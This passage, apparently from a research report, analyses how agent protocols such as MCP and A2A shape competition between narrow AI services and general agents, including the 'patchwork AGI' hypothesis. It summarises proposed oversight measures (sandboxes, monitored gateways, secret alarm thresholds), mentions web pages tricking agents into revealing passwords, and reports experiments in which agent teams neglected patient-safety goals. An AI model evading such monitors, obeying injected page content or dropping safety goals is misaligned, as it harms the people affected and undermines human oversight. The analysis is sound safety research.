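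An open protocol also gives toolmakers little control over who uses their tools. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that a protocol can specify how to describe and call a tool but usually leaves the orchestrator to decide which tool to call, how to rank it, and when to use its own version instead. They describe specialist AI firms "going headless", or giving up their own user interface and offering their functions to a general agent. Narrow services could multiply this way while general agents kept the customers.

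One reply is that models might become the commodity instead. Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss argue that models are already becoming commodities, in a policy brief summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *New Policy Brief from AI Disclosures Project* (2025). They think MCP could decentralise power, because technology companies would find it harder to lock in users by hoarding their data. But Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack* (2026), expect AI companies to escape the commodity trap by selling more than models, at the risk of locking customers in. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that MCP makes switching easier, but that model choice and login in the applications that use it remain partly specific to one provider. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss also co-wrote the more guarded *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025), which warns that without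 safeguards such protocols may simply move the bottlenecks.

Cheap models wouldn't reduce the use of agents anyway. In the example, if competition among agent companies holds their fee at $1, the fall in tool prices cuts the total price from $5 to $2, and sales rise from 500 reviews to 800. The agent companies lose their large profits, but firms use general agents 60% more than before the protocol.

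A better reply is that tools complement every kind of orchestrator. Cheaper tools also help a chemist who chooses each service by hand, or a hospital that runs a fixed workflow. A neutral protocol is therefore likely to increase the use of general agents, but it won't necessarily increase their market share. To shift the balance away from general agents, a protocol would have to help the alternatives more. Tunguz also notes that some industries, such as travel and cloud computing, survived when Google commoditised its complements, partly because specialists could focus on one thing.

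### Agents can often connect without a standard

A protocol has less influence if AI systems can work together without one. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that language-model agents increasingly can. An agent can read the documentation for two services, work out which fields correspond, and write code to convert one format into the other. If a service has no programming interface, the agent can use its website by clicking buttons and filling in forms. Marro and Torr therefore think companies won't be able to stop agents from connecting services, because a sufficiently advanced agent can use anything on a computer that a person can.

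If agents can write connectors cheaply, anyone adopting a standard gains less from it. In the earlier market of 20 applications and 500 tools, if a programmer charges $5,000 for each connector or adapter, a protocol cuts the total bill from $50 million to $2.6 million. If an agent can write each one for $5, the protocol cuts the bill from $50,000 to $2,600. The proportion saved is the same, but few industries would change what they build to save $47,400. A standard designed to exclude general agents would have even less influence, since the agents could often use the websites instead.

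Improvised connections also have problems. Marro and Torr warn that agents can match the wrong fields or omit important ones, which corrupts data without anyone noticing. Malicious web pages can trick agents into revealing passwords. Website owners also resist AI agents, and the internet company Cloudflare sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of nonsense pages. Marro and Torr still want open protocols such as MCP and A2A so that agents can find each other, delegate tasks and share data securely.

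General agents can manage without a common format, but a fixed program that joins a translator to a clause checker needs one. A protocol might therefore help simple combinations of narrow services more than it helps agents. That would also weaken the argument from complements. This reasoning holds only if agents can improvise connections nearly as good as standard ones, and the adoption of MCP by so many agent makers suggests that they can't yet.

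### Predictability and liability

Some buyers will pay more for a result that they can defend. Hydari and Muzaffar think whether they do depends on how much it costs to verify an output and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else. Specialist firms can sensibly let a general agent call their service where errors are cheap to detect and a supplier can guarantee the output, as may be true of extracting data from documents. But Hydari and Muzaffar consider an audit conclusion worthless without supporting documentation, and they expect whoever has to answer for such work to keep control of the evidence, the review and the signature.

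This kind of checking is harder with general agents than with a fixed chain of services, because the same request can produce a different sequence of tool calls each time. A reviewer may have to check how the agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. But Hydari and Muzaffar offer a theory with illustrations rather than data on what buyers do, and the theory mainly predicts who will keep responsibility. An audit firm could fit that theory while running a general model behind its own controls.

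Liability could slow autonomy more directly, and Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some settings. Suppose an agent makes a $50,000 mistake in one contract out of every 1,000, a human reviewer catches 80% of these mistakes, and each review costs $20. Review cuts the expected loss per contract from $50 to $10, so a firm that has to pay for the mistakes will spend the $20. If the agent improves to one mistake in 10,000, review cuts the expected loss only from $5 to $1, so the firm would be spending $20 to save $4.

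Liability therefore does most to preserve human review where mistakes are expensive and agents are unreliable, and it does less as agents improve. It also works only if the loss falls on whoever decides to skip the review. A firm that can pass the loss on to its customers has little reason to pay for a reviewer at either error rate. Even where liability works well, it gives firms more reason to keep human review than to choose narrow tools, because a person can review a general agent's contract as easily as one produced by three separate services.

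## A third view: joined narrow systems may become a general agent

Narrow services could win most of the market and, once joined through a shared protocol, still behave as a general agent that no company set out to build. A successful protocol would then have moved general agency from single models to the network without making it less common. Supporters and critics of such a protocol mostly treat narrow services and general agents as rivals, which leaves out this possibility.

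### AGI as a patchwork

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, make the fullest case for this possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. Agents have uneven skills, partly because the software developers build around a model for one field can make it worse at others. If each agent can pass on the work it does badly, the group can do things that no member can do alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, and a third runs code to find trends. An orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary.

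Cost pushes in the same direction, because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks and businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to produce many specialists, along with better software for choosing among them. They call protocols such as MCP and A2A a "critical enabler" of the patchwork, and think the spread of these standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. If standards cut the cost of integration to almost nothing, as supporters of a steering protocol hope, the network could become more complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

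The change could be gradual, or a better orchestrator could bring it about suddenly. People might not notice at first, because there would be no new model to test. To detect the change, they would have to look for groups of agents that, across many fields, routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. Humans could also be part of the patchwork, if the agents set the objectives and hired people for narrow or physical jobs.

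One premise of this view is now dated. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could manage only software tasks of under three hours, but the best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The more a single model can do, the less likely it is that a patchwork of narrow systems reaches AGI first. The cost argument still holds, because very capable models will still be a wasteful way to do simple jobs.

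### Why joined services need not form one agent

Drexler considered the general idea in 2019 and called the case for it "extraordinarily weak". People had assumed that a system made of rational agents must itself act as one rational agent. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But even a program that does nothing is consistent, and so is one that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could contradict the first. A translation service can therefore be rational in this sense without having any plans for the world.

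There is also no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, and rational agents can easily leave each other worse off than necessary. A customer can ask one service to criticise another's proposal, or give the job to a competitor, and neither would make sense if the services formed a single agent.

However, Drexler conceded that connected services might begin to behave like agents in risky ways without anyone intending it. He saw no clear boundary between agents and non-agents, and wrote that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour needed further study. So he denies that joined services must become an agent, while Tomašev and colleagues argue that they might.

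### A planner, a memory and an execution service

Suppose a firm buys a planner, a memory and an execution service from different makers. The planner takes a goal and a description of the situation and returns the next step. The memory stores records and returns the relevant ones on request. The execution service carries out one instruction, such as sending an email or placing an order, and reports the result. Each service stops when it has answered. The firm then writes a short program that calls the three services in a loop, with the standing goal of keeping supply costs down.

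| What the firm connects | What happens when a supplier refuses a discount |
|---|---|
| The planner alone | The employee who asked for the discount decides what to do |
| The planner and the execution service, once | The system reports the refusal and stops |
| The same two in a loop | The system tries other suppliers until it completes the purchase |
| The loop and the memory | Next year's purchase starts with the supplier that agreed |
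| The loop, the memory and the standing goal | The system also looks for savings that nobody asked for |

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, give three conditions for what they call functional agency. A system must choose actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and it rises sharply in the third row of the table, where the results of one step start to change the next. Only the last row has an open-ended goal, which no single purchase completes. The firm still chose that goal, but functional agency only requires the system to choose how to pursue it.

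Whether this agent is general depends on the planner and the tools. If the planner handles only purchasing and the execution service can only place orders, the firm has a narrow agent. Suppose instead that the planner can also reason about law, transport and staffing, and a protocol gives the execution service thousands of tools. The same loop then pursues an open-ended goal across many domains and chooses its own steps, which makes it a general agent even though every service in it still stops after each answer.

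Drexler had said that software need not act in an open world, accumulate changes over time, or pursue outcomes beyond the immediate task. The execution service adds the first of these abilities, the memory adds the second, and the standing goal adds the third. He is right that joining services does not by itself add any of them, but a firm can add all three with a short program and has a commercial reason to do so.

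The case is weaker evidence for the patchwork hypothesis than it may seem. A planner that can reason about law, transport and staffing is bounded in time but hardly narrow, so most of the general ability was there from the start. In a true patchwork, the planner would only pass legal questions to one specialist and transport questions to another, and still produce a sensible overall plan.

A group of systems can pursue a goal that none of its members pursues. This already happens in a common type of reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, while the critic is trained only to predict the true reward accurately. Neither maximises the true reward, but together they act as if they do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses this example to develop a formal test. Roughly, a group counts as a collective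 agent if treating it as one goal-directed agent successfully predicts its behaviour. The firm's system would probably pass, since assuming that it will do whatever lowers the cost of supplies predicts a lot about the loop and very little about the memory service.

### What the messages would reveal

The makers of the three services might never learn that they had contributed to an agent. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that under MCP, servers offer their capabilities and the model decides when to call them. The memory's maker would see records going in and out, and the execution service's maker would see a series of emails and orders. Only the planner's maker would receive the goal, without knowing whether a person or a program would act on the answer. The loop would exist only in the firm's software.

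A2A would reveal even less about how each participant works. Its agents advertise what they can do but need not disclose their plans, tools or prompts. Xiong and colleagues note that this protects companies' independence but makes it harder to find faults and assign liability, and they think serious use will require better audit trails than the protocol guarantees. Testing each service separately wouldn't solve the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that specialised agents could together acquire a dangerous capability even if none has crossed a risk threshold.

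Tomašev and colleagues would therefore regulate the market in which agents meet, as well as the agents. They propose four layers of protection:

- Market rules would keep agents in a sandbox, with controlled channels to the outside world. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and would put down a deposit before taking on risky work. Circuit breakers would halt trading if activity rose suddenly.
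- Every agent would have to meet minimum standards, such as resisting malicious prompts and stopping when told to.
- Overseers would watch for clusters of agents that were becoming unusually capable. They would keep their alarm thresholds secret so that agents couldn't stay just below them.
- Law and insurance would make someone pay for harm, perhaps by treating a group of agents as a single legal entity, like a corporation.

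The market rules also include firewalls between types of agent. In the firm's case, a firewall could force every message from the planner to the execution service through a monitored gateway, where the loop would be much easier to spot. Tomašev and colleagues think this could make a network easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can inspect messages between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

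That advantage depends on having the sandbox, and many of the proposed measures are still undeveloped. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the default as an agent economy that arises spontaneously and is fully open to the human economy, so that AI agents simply take part in it. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. A protocol that spreads only because companies find it convenient is unlikely to include such checks unless customers or insurers insist on them.

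### Teams of agents often fail to act as one

Two studies from late 2026 tested how teams of connected language-model agents behave. These agents are general systems, so the results are only indirect evidence about narrow services.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. It follows up a finding by Shen, Zhu and colleagues that teams of agents can accomplish more than single agents but are less aligned. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. No program could do both. Of the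 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two others, and at most 5 points with the remaining two. But capability didn't predict the gap in general. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

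Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The coders mostly kept to their own modules, so teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams. After the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news task, and it relies on how another language model labelled the transcripts.

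Peer review and group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. Teams that did both caught 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams, which put them slightly ahead of single agents. So the remedy worked by letting one member see and change the whole system, which makes a team more like a single agent. A person could take that role in a system of narrow services, though this would bring back the delays that Gwern describes.

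In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a scarce resource. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models, comparing a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams that could exchange messages and 7% for teams that could not. Agents were also less likely to act in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

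In a simulated clinic where agents could already share patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of urgent patients without direct messages, but only 70% with them. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the messaging teams' success to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In another setting, agents placed group orders before reading each other's requests. Paliskara and colleagues added a rule to the MCP server that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% honoured the request with the rule and 46% without it. This suggests that rules in the connecting software can change how a group of agents behaves, which matters to anyone hoping to use a protocol to steer the field.

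These results are evidence against the idea that connecting many agents is enough to turn them into one. But the agents in *Worse Together* had different users with competing wishes, while the firm's three services work towards one goal. The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* shared a goal but still neglected part of it. A network can evidently do harm without being a coherent agent.

Smaller experiments on whether groups of agents coordinate have had mixed results. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts had to choose between two services. In one version, all nine learned that one service was working again. When they all chose it, they completed fewer jobs than if each had chosen at random with the right odds. However, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes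 agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden target, knowing only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents with assigned personas settled into different roles, and an instruction to think about what the others might do made those roles complementary. Emergent coordination may not be very rare if one sentence in a prompt can produce it.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides accept that someone could deliberately build a general agent out of services. How easily one could emerge unintentionally is still an open question. Market statistics can't show this, because they would count the firm's planner, memory and execution service as three sales of narrow products.

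An experiment could help decide between Drexler's view and the patchwork hypothesis. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change, and gives a procedure for testing this. Researchers could connect narrow purchasing services through a protocol, give each an ordinary, bounded job, and then secretly change the rules so that bulk orders raise prices instead of lowering them. If the services kept ordering in bulk, Drexler's view would hold for that network. If the network began to split its orders without any part of it having been told to reduce costs, the patchwork hypothesis would look much stronger.

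Adding the loop, the memory and the standing goal one at a time would show which of them makes the difference, and repeating the test in law, logistics and medicine would show whether the resulting agent was general. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a complementary measure of whether a group of agents acts as a collective or as separate individuals. The services would have to be narrow, unlike the language models in all of the team experiments above. Otherwise, the test might only detect generality that the planner already had.

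## Can joined narrow services match one general agent?

For a protocol to shift the market, joined services need to be good enough for their price that firms buy them, even if general agents are still better at some things. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly compared teams of AI agents with single agents. But nearly all the agents in these comparisons are general language models, so there is much less evidence about truly narrow services.

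### How errors build up

Errors accumulate when services are joined, even if each service is very good. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The chain then succeeds only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A checker can recover most of the loss. If it catches 90% of failures and allows one retry, each step succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.998, and the chain succeeds about 95% of the time.

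This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the checker never rejects a good result. If it rejected 10% of good results, the chain would succeed about 92% of the time. If half of all failures recur on every retry because a service can't handle the input, the success rate falls to about 80%.

The same arithmetic applies to a general agent that takes 20 steps. The comparison depends on whether specialists fail less often at each step, whether someone can check the work between steps, and how much information is lost in handovers between services.

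In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) checked every move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Each call to a language model had to produce one move and received only the information needed for it. The system discarded badly formatted answers, which often indicate confused reasoning, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four would give about 99%.

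The system finished without a mistake, using fairly small models. But Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. The experiment is good evidence that bounded parts can be extremely reliable when someone already knows how to divide the work, but contracts and drug projects rarely come with a list of the correct steps.

### Teams of agents against single agents

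*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison between a single agent and teams of agents. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. There were four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined the two. All five setups had the same tools and prompts and similar computing budgets.

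| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with the worst kind of team | Change with the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The changes are relative, and the best teams in finance scored 63% in absolute terms. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks don't divide like this. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

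Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures describe the extra work that coordination failures cause along the way, not how often teams failed in the end. The teams' final failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. A single agent failed 53% of the time on average, so no team's failure rate could have been twice as high.

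The most widely discussed result is a rule of thumb that teams of agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it does better. If the rule is right, teams lose their advantage as models improve. The averages in the table fit the rule only loosely, since the best teams gained a little on office tasks even though a single agent scored 63%. The term behind the threshold is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks.

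In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy adviser. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. With no limit on computing, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

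However, the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, so it wrote orders without knowing what inputs the tools required. Of the orders to change records, the database agent carried out only about a quarter exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. The missing descriptions are a fairly important flaw for the protocol argument, because a protocol like MCP is designed to supply them.

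### Why splitting a task can hurt or help

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain the losses with information theory. Suppose one agent has all the relevant material C and writes a message M for the next. Because M depends only on C, it can't contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does (I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)). An ideal reader of the full material therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the message. In their experiments on questions that require linking several facts, single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

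The proof assumes that an agent uses everything it reads, but models often get worse as their context (the text they have to take into account) grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares this loss with the loss from summarising. In its illustrative example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, and its chance of error rises from about 1% on the first step to 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. If each handover to a fresh agent lowers reliability by about 2%, using a new agent for every step is more likely to produce an error-free ledger than using one agent throughout, once there are at least 22 transactions.

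They then measured both losses for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that splitting would do better beyond 10 steps. It did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the split system's success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test shorter tasks, so the crossover at 10 steps is still a prediction.

Better models can remove this advantage. In the simulations of *OrchBench* (2026), a single agent limited to 16,000 tokens had to keep compressing its notes, and teams scored 0.302 higher on the benchmark's quality score. When the limit rose to 128,000 tokens, the teams' lead fell to 0.007. A business built on splitting work to fit a model's limits could lose its advantage when the next model is released.

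How the work is divided also matters a great deal. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six systems that design their own teams of agents with the simpler method of asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. The simpler method usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost, although some teams did better on very hard mathematics questions.

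Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a team of agents by hand to solve a financial puzzle. Given a month of share prices, the team had to work out which of several investors first or last reached a profit target. One agent turned the question into a fixed form. An ordinary program then sent each investor's case to an agent that found the prices and another that did the sums, and compared the results. Anchan and Sen cite an improvement from 57.0% to 96.5% for GPT-5.

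This is probably the best result here for supporters of composition, because a fixed program rather than a general agent coordinated the bounded jobs. But experts designed the system for one type of question, and the older GPT-4o reasoned too poorly to benefit much. A protocol could make such a system easier to connect, but it wouldn't provide a way to divide the next problem into jobs.

Other results are mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that well-tuned teams use a given computing budget better than single agents. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs along with proofs that they work, splitting the job into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but not GPT-5 or two Claude 4.5 models. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), which tested only one small model, found almost no difference on simulated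 household tasks. A team of planner, executor and critic succeeded 76.9% of the time and a single agent 75.4%, but the team made 1.8 times as many model calls.

Using many agents can still help when speed matters more than cost. In *Agensh* (2026), a system that runs many agents without a central orchestrator, increasing the number of agents from 1 to 1,024 raised the share of tests passed on one large software task from 34% to 55%. The gain is useful but small for a thousandfold increase in agents.

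### Tools that interfere with each other

In most of these experiments, a single team designs all the parts. Buyers in an open market would combine parts from companies that have never tested them together. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes what can go wrong, based on a survey of 1,470 MCP servers.

When services are joined, their tools' names can clash. Microsoft's researchers found 775 tools with this problem, and 32 servers offered a tool called "search". Tools can also return too much text for a model to process. The median tool returned 98 tokens, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5 could take in at once. The researchers also cite a drop in performance of up to 85% for some models when they are given too many tools.

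Error reporting is the most serious problem for a chain of services. MCP has a flag for failed calls, but many servers return error messages as ordinary results. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify 5,983 unflagged results, and it labelled 3,536 of them (59%) as errors. Everyday failure rates are probably much lower, since the automated tests had no logins for many services. But a fixed program that relies on the flag would pass these errors on to the next step, so the checker in the 20-step calculation would catch far fewer than 90% of failures. A general model can often detect the failure from the message.

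Tools that work well alone can also work badly together. Microsoft gives the example of a team of agents that can reach the code-sharing site GitHub through a browser, the command line or an MCP server. If one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and the next agent may edit the wrong files.

Protocol designers could fix much of this. The researchers recommend separate namespaces, so that two tools called "search" can coexist, and published cards that list the length of a tool's answers and the models its developer tested it with. These changes would help general agents as well as fixed programs.

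### Mathematics went from a specialist to general models

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a rare comparison of specialised and general systems on the same test over several years. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, working from the ordinary text of the problems. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores.

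So the specialists' lead lasted about a year, which fits the critics' expectation that general models catch up. Olympiad problems should have suited specialists, since the task is well defined and answers are either right or wrong. But mathematics is also mostly reasoning in text, which developers of language models work hardest to improve.

Combining systems remained useful after the specialists lost their lead. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had been trying for about 90 years to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to do the work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model and includes a version of the proof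 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This is a major success for joined systems, but the joined parts were general. It also doesn't show how much using many agents helped, because OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with one agent given the same total computing budget. The clearest role for a narrow tool was checking. Lean does one bounded job and comes close to an ideal checker, because it rejects invalid proofs however persuasive the text is. Few fields outside mathematics have a checker as good.

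### Where specialists still do well

Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting look different from mathematics. AlphaFold's lead developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on it. Google DeepMind's 2024 weather model, GenCast, beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97% of the measures its developers tested. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model as part of its regular service since 2025.

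In both fields, developers had a lot of numerical data, a fixed type of output and a good way to score it. A language model could perhaps learn to produce a ten-day forecast one token at a time, but it would take more computing than a specialised model, which delivers the forecast in minutes. Specialised models therefore seem least likely to be replaced by general ones where the work isn't mainly text.

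The case for small language models is mostly about cost. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, objects to the custom of sending all of an agent's requests to one large general model, even though many are simple. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and falling back on large ones for the hardest cases. Both papers make arguments about design. A small model isn't necessarily narrow, but developers can train one cheaply for a single job.

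In the fallback design, narrow services could handle most requests without earning most of the money. Suppose, with invented prices, that a large model costs 10 cents per request and a small one costs half a cent. A firm that sends 1,000 requests to the large model pays $100. If the small model tries every request first and passes on the 20% it can't handle, the firm pays $5 for the small model and $20 for the large one. The firm saves 75%, but 80% of its spending still goes to the large model.

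Scientists are also building hybrids, in which a general model calls narrow tools. ToolUniverse's *AI-Tool Interaction Protocol*, from a Harvard Medical School laboratory, gives AI systems access to more than 1,000 scientific tools in a common format, including over MCP. A model can search for "predict protein binding affinity" and get back a list that includes Boltz-2, a specialised program for predicting how molecules bind to proteins. It can then send Boltz-2 a protein and a molecule, and receive a predicted binding strength and a confidence score.

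ToolUniverse is close to the drug-design system that supporters of composition imagine. A chemist can call its tools from a short program, and a wrongly formatted request returns an error explaining what the tool expected. But its diagram has a language model at the top, and one of the tools the model can call is a human expert. Drexler wanted people to make the decisions and call on AI services for help, whereas here the AI can decide when to call on a person. As in the contract review example, the tools and the agent are complements, so narrow services could flourish without taking business from general agents.

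### When buyers prefer modular products

In the early 2000s, the business scholar Clayton Christensen and colleagues developed a theory about when products made from separate parts outcompete integrated ones. While products fall short of what customers need, companies compete on performance. The best performance comes from integrated designs, in which one company adjusts all the parts to suit each other. Standard interfaces rule out some of those adjustments. Once products are better than most customers need, people stop paying for extra performance and care more about price, convenience and choice. Modular designs then have the advantage, because specialised suppliers can each improve or replace one part. In the classic example, IBM designed its early mainframes as whole systems, while later makers of personal computers assembled parts from many suppliers.

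Microsoft's researchers describe a similar pattern in AI, where companies got the best performance from agents by designing, training and testing them together with their tools. The researchers expect strategies that rely heavily on this to work less well over time, as agents and tools from different makers increasingly have to work together.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that modular services will win first in routine work, such as translating ordinary documents or extracting figures from invoices, where AI is already good enough for many buyers. Integrated agents should keep their lead in long research or software projects, where customers still want better performance than they can get. A protocol would then have the most influence in mature markets and the least on the most capable agents.

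This prediction has two weaknesses. Customers' needs may grow as fast as AI improves, because a firm that can automate its invoices soon wants to automate its whole finance department. Integrated products can also survive after they become good enough. Apple still designs the iPhone's hardware and operating system together, even though most phones have long been able to do what most people need.

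The parts of a modular industry also don't have to be narrow. Most makers of personal computers bought their processors from Intel and their operating system from Microsoft, and those two suppliers earned much of the industry's profit. A modular AI industry could likewise combine thousands of interchangeable tools with a general agent from one of a few companies. Christensen's theory would then be right about the industry's structure, but standards would not have steered the field away from general agents.

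A direct test would give the same narrow services to a fixed program, a human professional and a general agent, and compare all three with a general agent that has only basic tools. Each system would need the same total budget, including the cost of designing and supervising it. Half the tasks should follow a known procedure, and half should include surprises, such as a missing document or a supplier that changes its terms. If the program or the professional came close to the agents on the routine tasks, joined services would be good enough for a large market. If they also came close on the tasks with surprises, and did so again with the next generation of models, the case for steering would be much stronger. Researchers could also follow buyers in a field where AI already meets most needs, such as translation, to see whether they move to separate services or stay with a general agent that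 does the job equally well.

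## What today's agent protocols favour

Buyers who want to combine services today will probably do it over MCP, usually with a general language model deciding which services to call. The protocol doesn't require a language model, since a person or a fixed program can also make the calls, but much of what MCP adds is useful only to a caller that can understand natural language.

### One MCP exchange

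A host, in MCP's terms, is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat assistant. Inside it, a client manages the connection to a server, the program that offers the tools. Suppose the employee with the German contract asks an assistant to check it for unusual terms, and the firm has connected the assistant to a clause checker's server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tool calls, describes roughly this sequence:

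1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list, in which each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal description of the inputs it accepts. One entry might be "check_clauses", with two inputs: the contract's text and the country whose law applies.
2. The application shows the list to the language model, along with the employee's request.
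3. The model chooses "check_clauses" and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the checker and returns the flagged clauses.
5. The client passes the result to the model, which answers the employee or chooses another tool.

If the model gives a country that the checker doesn't cover, the server returns an error. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

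The last three steps can repeat as often as the model and the application allow. The same loop turned a planner and an execution service into an agent in the purchasing example, and it is already present in every MCP application that lets its model make several calls in a row.

### A caller that can read

The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that a language model can find and use them automatically, but it also allows any other arrangement. For example, a chemist can call MCP tools from a script, and a firm can write a program that always calls a translator and then a clause checker.

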